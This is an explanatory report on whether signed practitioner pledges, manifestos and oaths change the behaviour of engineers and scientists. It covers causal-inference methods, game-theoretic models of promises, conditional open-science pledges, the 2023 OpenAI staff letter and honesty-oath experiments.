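# Do Signed Practitioner Pledges Change Engineering Behavior? Evidence from Software and Science

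## What counts as a signed pledge, and how its effect can be measured

A signed practitioner pledge is a public statement in which engineers, scientists or other technical workers declare, under their own names, what they will or will not do in their work. It is one of several kinds of signed document, along with manifestos, professional codes of ethics, open letters and companies' public commitments. People sign these documents hoping to change something, but it takes evidence to establish whether anything changed and whether the signatures contributed.

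The texts differ a good deal in what they ask of a signer. *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001) lists four things that the seventeen programmers who signed it had come to value more than four others, but it contains no promises. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. An observer can, at least in principle, catch someone breaking the weapons pledge, but it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking the manifesto.

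It makes sense to sort these documents by what a person does by signing. Signers of a manifesto state values. Signers of a code of ethics accept the written rules of a professional body or an employer, such as the code of the Association for Computing Machinery. Signers of a pledge, as this report uses the word on its own, make a promise about their own conduct, such as the weapons signers' promise to refuse a particular act. Signers of an open letter, such as the 2023 "pause letter" on AI, mainly ask somebody else to act. Sometimes the signer is an organisation, as with the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Some documents fit more than one category. The weapons pledge also appeals to governments for laws, so anyone who wants to know whether it "worked" has to decide whether they are asking about the promise or the appeal.

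A signature is also an imperfect record of what someone believes. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of the pause letter's earliest signers, notes that even among the experts the organisers had approached personally, not all agreed with every line. Presumably some people who shared every worry in the letter never signed it. Comparing signers with non-signers therefore only roughly compares people who agree with a statement with those who don't.

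### Four outcomes

A pledge can change signers' own conduct, the conduct of the wider profession, employers' policy, or the law, and success on one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a thousand engineers promise not to build a certain kind of surveillance tool, and three years later a legislature bans it. The signers may not have turned down any work in the meantime, engineers who never signed may not have come to avoid such work, and employers may have kept the product until the ban forced them to drop it.

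If a pledge's expectations about proper conduct spread to people who never signed, which sociologists would call norm diffusion, the gap between signers and non-signers narrows. A researcher who measures only that gap could then conclude that the pledge had little effect, even if it had changed the whole profession.

### Selection and the effect of signing

Signers' own conduct is the easiest of the four to count, and the obvious way of counting it misleads. People who promise to avoid a practice tend to be people who disliked it already. The difference between signers and non-signers that existed before anyone signed is the selection effect. The effect of signing is the change in conduct that the signature caused, compared with what the same people would have done without it. An observer who arrives afterwards sees the two added together:

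observed gap = effect of signing + prior difference

In a hypothetical study, researchers record how often two groups of engineers avoid a practice, before and after one group signs a pledge against it.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signers | 58% | 62% | +4 points |
| Non-signers | 50% | 51% | +1 point |
| Gap | 8 points | 11 points | +3 points |

After the pledge, the gap between signers and non-signers was 11 points, but 8 of those points were there beforehand. Signers rose by 4 points and non-signers by 1, which leaves 3 points to attribute to the pledge. The follow-through rate is the share of signers with checkable conduct who did what they pledged. It would be 62% if the researchers could check everybody, but 58% of signers were already doing what they would later pledge.

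The subtraction in the bottom right corner is a difference-in-differences estimate: the change in the group that got the treatment minus the change in the group that did not. According to Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, it goes back to the 1840s and is now the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Their own running example, the expansion of public health insurance in some American states in 2014, has a gap that is nearly all prior difference. Counties in the expanding states had 54.7 fewer adult deaths per 100,000 that year than counties in states that held back. The year before, they had 54.8 fewer. The estimated effect is an increase of 0.1 deaths. (With counties weighted by population it becomes a reduction of 2.6, because that version averages over adults and not over counties.)

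The second term in the formula should be the gap that would have existed afterwards if nobody had signed. No one can observe that gap, so difference-in-differences uses the earlier gap instead. This is valid if signers, without signing, would have changed by the same amount as non-signers did, which in the invented example means going from 58% to 59%. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Baker and colleagues describe it as "fundamentally untestable" because no one can observe how signers would have changed without signing. Researchers can only gather indirect evidence, for instance by checking whether the two groups resemble each other in other things that might drive the trend.

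It can fail in several ways, and the invented figures would look identical in each case:

- The signers may already have been turning against the practice, and signed because they were turning. If they would have reached 62% anyway, the effect of signing is zero.
- They may have changed early, in preparation. If 3 points' worth of signers gave up the practice in the months before they signed, because they were about to sign, their proper starting point is 55% and the effect is 6 points.
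- The pledge may have reached the non-signers too. If it caused their 1-point rise, the effect on signers is 4 points.

The first failure is the most worrying for pledges, because people so often sign things at the moment they change their minds. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) proves that the parallel trends assumption holds exactly when the change people would have shown without the treatment is unrelated, on average, to whatever led them to choose it. A growing conviction is therefore a problem, but a stable one need not be, because it can show up as a constant gap that the subtraction removes. A researcher who is unwilling to assume anything about why people sign can rely on parallel trends only if everyone's conduct would have shifted by the same amount without the pledge.

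### Constrain or screen

Political scientists have debated this problem in the case of treaties, and the title of von Stein (2005), *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, summarizes it well. A treaty constrains if signing it changes how a state acts, and screens if the states that sign would have acted the same way without signing.

Von Stein's case was Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which a state promises not to restrict payments abroad for current transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons had reported in 2000 that states which signed were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She concluded that signing itself restrained states, because breaking the promise would hurt them. Von Stein reanalyzed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. Before any adjustment, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354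 yearly observations (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%).

However, much of the change came before states signed. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually pressed members to sign only after they had cut their restrictions, so the selection was close to deliberate. Von Stein then fitted a model in which unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, could influence both the decision to sign and later conduct. She estimated that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard model had attributed to the treaty. The remaining effect was a 13-point reduction in the first year after a state had lifted its restrictions, and virtually nothing after that.

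Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. Their best point is that a promise can both screen who signs and change what signers do. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that mean to keep it will want to sign, so we should expect screening when a promise has force. Those governments also have a reason to start complying before they sign, in which case the treaty causes some of the improvement that precedes signing. The same ambiguity would arise if an engineer left a weapons company and signed a pledge against military work a month later, because it would be unclear whether leaving led her to sign or she left because she planned to sign.

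Simmons and Hopkins argued that most of von Stein's reduction came from her other modelling choices, especially how she accounted for the passage of time. With those choices held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 13.7 points to 9.8 in the first year and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. They preferred to match each signer with a non-signer that had looked the same beforehand. They could match 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled in missing data, and estimated that signing cut the chance of restrictions by 24.2 points in the following year.

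The 95% interval around that figure runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes both von Stein's estimate of 13 and Simmons's of 27. Matching also adjusts only for measured differences, and von Stein's objection was about unmeasured ones. So the exchange did not settle how much Article VIII constrains its signers. Still, all of these estimates, including Simmons's original one, are far below the raw gap of 50 points, which is all that a casual comparison of signers and non-signers would show.

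### Which evidence deserves more trust

Studies of pledges use five broad designs. The strongest is the randomised experiment, in which the researcher randomly chooses whom to ask to sign. The two groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the prior difference drops out of the formula. Some people will refuse, so the fair comparison is between everyone who was asked and everyone who was not. NSW, an American job-training programme, offers a rare chance to see how much randomisation matters, because its experimental results can be used to check other methods. When Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed it, the plain difference-in-differences estimate was far from the experimental result. Adjusting for participants' background characteristics brought it closer.

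The next method is to track signers alongside a comparison group. Its reliability depends on how similar the groups were before signing, as research on American teenagers' pledges to abstain from sex until marriage illustrates. Rosenbaum's *Patient Teenagers?* (2009) started with 3,440 adolescents who in 1995 had neither pledged nor had sex. By the following year, 289 of them reported having pledged. Before pledging, 64% of these 289 went to church at least weekly, compared with 36% of the others. Rosenbaum matched them with 645 non-pledgers who had similar religious backgrounds, attitudes to sex and many other characteristics. Five years later, 53% of the pledgers and 57% of their matches had had premarital sex, a difference that chance could easily explain.

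A rival study, which its lead author Steven Martino described in RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), also compared pledgers with similar non-pledgers, and did find an effect. After three years, 42% of pledgers were still virgins, compared with 33% of non-pledgers. Martino's explanation is that his pledgers were younger and he followed them for less time, so a pledge might delay sex for a few years without changing longer-term outcomes. That is plausible, but one of the two matched groups may also have been a worse match than it looked, and neither design can rule this out. Another weakness is that 82% of Rosenbaum's pledgers denied five years later that they had ever pledged, so a researcher who had asked only then would have put most of them in the wrong group. Published lists of signatures avoid this problem.

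Tracking signers without a comparison group ranks third. It provides a useful follow-through rate but doesn't measure the effect of signing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments, and the scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. All sixteen had signed, so we can't tell from the scores what any of them would have done without signing.

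Below that is before-and-after history, in which a writer compares a profession's practice before and after a document appeared and credits the document with the whole change, including any part caused by other events in those years. Single cases, such as one resignation or one cancelled contract, rank last. A single case can show that something is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens.

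This ranking applies to claims about signers' own conduct. For effects on the wider profession, employers or the law, history and single cases are often the best evidence available, because nobody can randomise whether a profession gets a manifesto or a parliament gets an open letter. The ranking can reverse for these effects. If an employer recorded in internal papers that it dropped a contract because of a staff petition, that one case is stronger evidence than a trend that happens to change in the right year.

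## When a promise is worth keeping: cheap talk, reputation and conditional pledges

Most practitioner pledges have no legal force. An engineer who promises never to work on autonomous weapons and then takes a job building them breaks no law and forfeits no deposit. Why expect signing to change what she does? Economists have studied similar questions since the 1970s, mostly about job applicants.

### When a costless statement informs

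Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements often convey information. In their example, a company called Rayco has to decide which of two jobs to give an applicant, Sally. One job needs high ability. The other suits someone of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco doesn't. If she prefers whichever job fits her, she can tell Rayco the truth and be believed, because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

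Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would make the same claim as a high-ability Sally, so Rayco learns nothing from it.

The same signed pledge can inform one audience and not another, depending on whether the signer has a reason to be honest with each. An engineer who tells a recruiter that she won't work on surveillance may well be believable, because both of them want to avoid a bad match. But the public has no reason to believe an engineer who wants its admiration and would enjoy it whatever he went on to build.

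Most cases fall in between. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that a speaker whose interests partly match the audience's reveals only the rough category that the truth falls into. They also proved that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Suppose, for example, that engineers' real commitment to avoiding a practice ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and each engineer would like the public to think she is 10 points more committed than she is. Exact scores would be useless, because everyone would add 10, the public would learn to subtract 10, and everyone would then add 20. But two broad categories can still be informative. Suppose engineers below 30 call their commitment weak and those above 30 call it strong. The public will assume the average for each group, which is 15 for the weak and 65 for the strong. An engineer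 at 25 would like to pass for 35, which is 20 points from 15 but 30 points from 65, so she honestly says "weak" because saying "strong" would exaggerate her commitment far more than she wants.

If every engineer wanted to seem 25 points more committed, no dividing line would work and everybody would say "strong". This is a problem for organisers who hope prestige will attract signers, because the more people want credit for signing, the less anyone can learn from a signature. In the extreme case where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, neither side does better than if the speaker had said nothing meaningful, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024).

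### Signals that cost something

When an audience can't trust what people say, it can look at whether they have done something costly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a costly act is informative only if it costs less for the people the audience is trying to identify. In his model, an employer can't tell apart two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the company. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5.

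Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 she gets without it. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

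Typing a name into a web form takes sincere and insincere signers the same few seconds, so it fails Spence's test. Turning down a well-paid weapons job passes, at least if people who object to weapons would have hated the work and so lose less by refusing. A pledge can also pass if breaking it later brings a penalty, because only people who expect to break it expect to be penalized. Simmons and Hopkins use this logic to argue that a treaty with real force will screen who signs it.

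Spence was describing people who enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he noted that the effort or expense of sending a signal takes the place of that reputation. Most engineers probably sign few pledges in a career, so they resemble his applicants, though a famous researcher at the top of the list of signatories has more reputation to lose.

### Keeping or breaking a pledge

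A simple model puts these incentives together. Let T be what a signer would gain by breaking her pledge, p the chance that other people notice, R the damage to her reputation if they do, and d the discomfort she feels at breaking her word even if nobody finds out. She keeps the pledge if

d + pR ≥ T

For pure cheap talk, d and R are zero, but there is good reason to think d is often positive. *Cheap Talk* cites bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers with private information. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Economists have since built this idea into their models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, people are assumed to be able to withhold information but not lie.

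Here is the choice for a signer who would gain 10 by breaking her pledge:

| Invented case | d | p | R | d + pR | Choice when T = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others rarely notice a breach | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | Break |
| Others notice half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | Keep |
| Others rarely notice, but the penalty is heavy | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 12 | Keep |

With R at 20, she switches from breaking to keeping once p reaches 0.4.

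In this model, a pledge can change the conduct only of signers whose T is above zero but no greater than d + pR. Signers with T at or below zero have nothing to gain from a breach and would have avoided the practice anyway, while those with T above d + pR break the pledge. The upper limit is 4 when p is 0.1 and 12 when p is 0.5.

Four features of a pledge should therefore matter. First, it should name a specific act. Nobody can point to the day on which an engineer stopped working "responsibly", so p is close to zero for a vague promise. I expect d to be small too, because it is easy to persuade yourself that you have kept one.

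A breach should also be visible. Even specific acts can be secret. Anyone can look up where a scientist published, but few people can find out what an engineer did on a classified project. A breach should also carry a real penalty, such as losing a professional licence or a contract, which raises R. A heavy enough penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, as in the last row of the table, but it will also put some people off signing.

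Finally, withdrawing should carry a penalty. Suppose the signer in the middle row can take her name off the list for a penalty of 3 and then do as she likes. Breaking the pledge while still on the list would lose her 12, more than the 10 she stands to gain. By withdrawing first, she gains the 10 and loses only 3, so she comes out 7 ahead and the pledge doesn't hold her.

Real signers don't do these calculations, and most could only guess at their own R. But the model's predictions can still be tested. For example, it predicts that people will keep promises about where they publish more often than equally demanding promises about secret work.

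### Promises that depend on other people

So far T, the gain from breaking a pledge, has been fixed, but it often depends on what everyone else does. Scientists who joined the boycott of the publisher Elsevier faced a social dilemma, since each could benefit from the others' boycott while continuing to publish in Elsevier's journals.

*Cheap Talk* includes a two-person version in which colleagues get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so "I will put in high effort" is hard to believe. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a statement. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to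 a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests. The promise to work hard fails both, because the speaker would like her colleague to believe it even if she plans to slack, and she would still gain by slacking if he believed it.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes two problems, using the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. The table shows one resident's payoff under three rules.

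| Rule | Others stay home, you help | Others stay home, you stay home | Others help, you help | Others help, you stay home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people volunteer | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everybody volunteers | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

With no agreement, a resident may stay home because she fears wasting her effort on a dike that others won't finish, or because she hopes to get the dike without working on it. If work starts only when enough people volunteer, she no longer risks wasted effort, but she still gains 50 by letting the others do it. Requiring everybody to volunteer removes that gain too, because the dike doesn't get built without her.

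In an assurance contract, people contribute only if enough others do. A conditional pledge applies this idea to conduct, with signers promising to do something once a stated number of others have also signed. A pledge that takes effect at 500 signatures in a field of many thousands resembles the middle row. It reassures researchers who are willing to act but afraid of acting alone, but does little about those who would rather leave it to 500 other people.

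Even when everybody must join, a resident who expects the others to stay home has no reason to volunteer. If volunteering takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, she has a reason not to. Her pessimism then helps cause the outcome she expected.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, were more hopeful about money. In their model, neighbours contribute to a streetlight, and a collector refunds everyone if the total falls short. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both giving nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay the whole 1 alone, but it is fragile. Neither neighbour would sensibly give more than 0.6, so each can work out that the light needs at least 0.4 from her, and the refund means she loses nothing by offering it. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, once we rule out foolish strategies such as paying 1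 for something worth 0.6, the neighbours always build the light if it is worth more to them in total than it costs.

Their proof relies on everyone knowing what the light is worth to everyone else, and they warn that people without this knowledge may give too little. Tabarrok's solution is for the organiser to pay everyone who signed if the scheme fails. With this payment, if the scheme needs every member of the group, each person is better off signing whatever they expect the others to do. The scheme can still fail when people's valuations are private. In one of his examples, where valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an organiser maximises profit by requiring about half the group to sign, and the scheme succeeds only about half the time.

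Researchers can't always tell how much support there is by counting the people who have already acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she will. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot, although the crowd would be almost identical.

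A conditional pledge could in principle get around this gap, because everyone in the second crowd could truthfully promise to act if the other 99 did. Granovetter also applied his model to strikes, where being one of a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they joined than teachers with tenure would. A junior researcher deciding whether to boycott a prestigious journal is presumably in a similar position.

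But while the streetlight collector already holds the money when donations reach the target, a pledge organiser who reaches the target number of signatures has only a list of names. Each person on it still has to decide whether to do what she promised.

### How researchers' conditional pledges have fared

Project Free Our Knowledge, a website run by researchers, has tried several conditional pledges in science. The UK Reproducibility Network (UKRN) explains that signatures stay anonymous and inactive unless a campaign reaches its threshold, which protects signers from repercussions if too few people join.

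The Center for Open Science (COS) helped promote a campaign for preregistration, the practice of recording a study's hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. According to COS's *Take the Preregistration Pledge with Project Free Our Knowledge*, signers pledged to preregister one study within two years, but only once 100 people in their field had signed.

Free Our Knowledge's *Preregistration Pledge* (2020) opened in December 2020. An organiser reported in its public discussion that by September 2021 it had stalled at around 70 signatures in psychology and fewer in other fields. The organiser wondered whether to drop the threshold and ask signers to go ahead anyway. Another participant, who had just signed, said they already preregistered everything. T was presumably zero or less for that signer, so they would have kept the pledge without it changing how often they preregistered.

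*An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023) describes a similar campaign for sharing research code, which neuroscientists started at the Brainhack event in 2021. A later campaign in cognitive science asked more of its signers. Once 500 researchers had signed, each would publish at least one article within five years in a "diamond" open-access journal, which charges neither readers nor authors. In *Pledging to sustainable open access in the field of cognitive sciences*, Trentacosti (2024) interviewed Mihaela Cimpian, one of the campaign's founders, in June 2024, when it had 138 signatures. Cimpian explained that a higher target might never be reached, while a lower one might not persuade researchers that signing was worthwhile. Signers who failed to publish would face no personal consequences, although their names would be public by then.

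A funding application from the same year, which raised no money, suggests what the organisers expected. Kemp, in *Free Our Knowledge*, put the chance of reaching 500 signatures within a year at about 50%, or 80% with $10,000 for a part-time assistant. Kemp would have called it "a great milestone" if 20% of signers had an accepted article after one year.

These campaigns may have attracted so few people because researchers didn't care enough, hadn't heard of them, or were waiting for each other. It is hard to tell which from the low counts alone. We also can't learn from the preregistration campaign whether a conditional pledge changes conduct once it takes effect, because that pledge still hadn't taken effect in September 2021.

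Conditional schemes can work in academic publishing when institutions put up money. BioOne, a publisher of biology journals, runs a "Subscribe to Open" scheme, which makes its journals free for everyone to read if enough libraries keep paying for subscriptions. According to Research Information's *BioOne reaches sustainability threshold for 2026 Subscribe to Open pilot*, BioOne reached its target for 2026 and will open that year's volumes of 71 titles. Libraries were continuing to pay for something they already bought, and BioOne could count the money. Cimpian's signers, by contrast, would have had to send their own work to less prestigious journals, at some risk to their careers.

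### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The most striking success of a signed threat by technical workers came at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as board chairman, and he resigned the same day. Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and the board chose Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

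On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the board that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for them all. They said they would do this "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and the number soon passed 700, out of roughly 770 employees. Among them was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, who had taken part in dismissing Altman and now said he regretted it.

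Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four remaining directors left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back. So the signers won most of their demands within about two days.

The threat was serious because so many employees signed. A company can replace twenty engineers, but OpenAI could hardly have continued without nine-tenths of its staff. Once most colleagues seemed ready to leave, staying meant working at a nearly empty company, so the threat became self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense. Signing was also safer for the seven-hundredth person than for the first, as Granovetter's model would suggest.

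Microsoft's offer made it easier for employees to leave. Employees who resign in protest usually give up their salary and have to find new work, but these employees could expect to keep working with the same colleagues under the same boss. The board also had the power to grant the main demands itself, without waiting for a legislature or a whole industry to agree. Because the signers spoke of leaving imminently, the directors had to decide before enthusiasm could fade, and everyone would soon have seen whether the signers were bluffing.

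We don't know how many of the signers were prepared to resign. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and the board gave way before anyone had to follow through. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter wasn't the only pressure on the board. Still, the board probably would not have reversed itself so quickly if only fifty people had signed.

Few practitioner pledges have these advantages. Signers of the 2018 weapons pledge work for many different employers, have no joint job offer to fall back on, and made a promise with no end date. Even the Google and OpenAI staff who signed a joint letter about military AI in 2026 had two employers to persuade. The OpenAI employees of 2023 also had a financial reason to want their demands met, because many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put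 that deal in doubt. Most pledges instead ask signers to give up something they would otherwise gain.

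## Whether the act of signing changes the signer: experiments on oaths and promises

If a pledge carries no penalty and nobody can see whether a signer keeps it, only her reluctance to break her word holds her to it. Experimenters can measure that reluctance by choosing at random who makes a promise and then giving everyone the same chance to cheat. Most have studied honesty oaths, because lying for money is easy to set up and count.

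### Twenty-one oaths and a tax game

The largest of these experiments is a megastudy, which tests many treatments side by side. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tried 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting numbers online, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as tax. Someone who had earned $4 owed $1.40, but could report $2 and pay 70 cents. As Young (2025) explains in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, lying had no repercussions. The researchers knew what everyone had earned, so they could calculate the unpaid tax. Some participants took an oath before the sorting task, others took one just before reporting their income, and a control group took none.

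*Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (IESE Business School, 2025) reports that ten of 21 oaths raised compliance, the share of real income that people reported, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The average gain across all 21 was 3.9 points. There was little room for improvement, because about three-quarters of participants reported their full income.

In Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise*, the most successful oath cut the share of tax that went unpaid from 21.9% to 11.6%. People who took it declared that they would be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". The second most successful oath stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Some of the other successful oaths either pointed out that the tax went to the Red Cross, so a lie meant less money for people in need, or described honesty as all or nothing.

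The other eleven oaths had no detectable effect. They included lines such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society", and appeals to the guilt a liar would feel. Twenty of the 21 oaths combined a statement of this kind with a plain declaration of honesty, so at least ten of the ineffective oaths contained a promise to be honest. A general promise did little unless something in the text tied it to the act in question. The researchers argue that specific wording makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves, which fits what the keep-or-break model predicts for vague promises.

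Forty-four researchers proposed and chose the oaths. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best, although the experts came closer. People who draft pledges for engineers usually have no data on how different wordings perform, so they probably can't pick the best one either.

The 8.5-point gain probably overstates the effect somewhat, because it was the best of 21 results, and the best result usually owes something to luck. Five members of the same team had found smaller effects in seven earlier experiments with 7,566 people in the UK, the US and Mexico. In most of them, participants privately picked one of six shapes, learned how much money each shape was worth, and then reported which they had picked. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but they could tell that a group included some if it reported too many valuable shapes. *Commitment to honesty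 oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) estimated that typing out an oath reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations, a small effect. In one of the seven experiments, the oath group was, if anything, more dishonest. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated a benefit of 0.24, but it also found signs that journals had favoured positive results.

### Signing at the top

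*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In the first experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. This was the best-known finding about signatures for most of the 2010s, and governments put time and effort into applying it.

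Kristal, Whillans and colleagues then failed to find the effect in six experiments with 5,794 people (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). All five of the original researchers joined them for the last experiment, which closely repeated the first one from 2012. The table gives the effect of signing at the top in standard deviations, where negative numbers mean less cheating.

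| Experiment | People | Effect of signing at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012, first laboratory experiment | 101 | −1.05 |
| 2012, second laboratory experiment | 60 | −0.53 |
| 2012, car insurance customers | 13,488 | −0.20 |
| 2020, largest online experiment | 2,522 | 0.01 |
| 2020, repeat of the first laboratory experiment | 1,235 | −0.04 |

Kristal and colleagues also posted the data from the insurance experiment, in which customers had reported their cars' mileage. They had noticed that the two groups' mileage differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment, and suspected that the randomisation had gone wrong. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, concluded that somebody had fabricated the data, though it could not tell from the file who had done so. The distances driven between the two readings were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with 1,339 customers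 between 45,000 and 50,000 and none above. Customers had often rounded their first reading to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the second readings showed no rounding. Half of the first readings for customers' main cars were in a different font, and appeared to be copies of the other half with a small random number added. The journal retracted the paper that year.

In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the same bloggers, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023), also found signs in the first laboratory experiment's spreadsheet that someone had moved participants by hand from one group to another. The out-of-order rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

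So there is no good evidence that it matters where on a form people sign. Nearly all of these experiments compared signing in one place with signing in another, however, and Kristal and colleagues stress that they make no claim about oaths or honour codes in general. One of their six experiments included people who signed nothing, and found no difference between them and people who signed at the bottom. But it had only 444 people across six groups, far too few to detect an effect as small as 0.13.

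Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely co-wrote both the 2012 paper and the megastudy, which has 42 authors. In September 2026, a journal retracted a second well-known paper by Ariely, a 2002 study of self-imposed deadlines, after a failed replication and evidence of tampering, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University led the megastudy, and nobody has raised comparable doubts about its data in any of these investigations. The seven smaller experiments, which neither Mazar nor Ariely co-wrote, also point in the same direction.

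### Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

Economists have two main explanations for why an oath would work when breaking it carries no penalty. People may feel guilty about disappointing someone who was counting on them, or they may dislike going back on their word regardless of what anyone expects.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg argued in *Promises and Partnership* (2006) that guilt leads people to keep promises. In their game, one player decides whether to trust another. The trusted player can then keep $14 and leave her partner with nothing, or take $10 and give the partner a good chance of $12. When trusted players could first send a message, many promised to cooperate, and cooperation rose. The researchers argued that a promise raises the partner's hopes, and that the person who made it would feel guilty about disappointing them. But a simple dislike of breaking promises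 would have produced the same behaviour.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone. He let pairs of players exchange messages, then swapped some of the partners and told only the player who was about to decide. That player could read what someone else had promised her new partner, who still expected the promise to be kept. Players were considerably more generous when they had made the promise themselves. Guilt alone does not explain this difference, because the partners expected the promise to be kept in both cases.

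Vanberg's evidence suggests that a promise mostly motivates the people who made it, so a pledge would have to spread norms to non-signers in some other way. If guilt about disappointing others were the main force, a pledge that led the public to expect more of all engineers might also influence those who hadn't signed.

Reputation adds to this private motive. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) uses a game in which a financial adviser sees three cards, each equally likely to have a star or be blank, and tells an investor how many have stars. If the investor invests, the computer draws one of the cards, and the investor gains only if it has a star. The adviser gains whenever the investor invests, so she is tempted to exaggerate. She can usually do so without being caught, because a single card can't disprove, for example, a claim of two stars when there is one.

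Without an oath, about 10% of advisers were always truthful. The figure was about 40% when advisers had to swear to tell the truth but knew that investors were unaware of the oath, and about 75% when investors knew too. The first increase can't come from worry about what investors would think of an oath-breaker. It could come partly from worry about the experimenters, who saw everything, although advisers' questionnaire answers suggested that their opinion of themselves mattered more. The second increase does come from investors knowing, even though players changed partners between rounds and couldn't punish a particular liar. The share of advisers who told lies that no investor could have detected also fell, from 87% to 23%.

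The oath had much less effect on the investors. Those who didn't know about it still learned to trust the honest advisers. Those who knew about it but faced advisers who mostly lied invested much as people did when there was no oath. People who have any experience with those making a promise seem to rely on that experience.

### Oaths among managers, bankers and accountants

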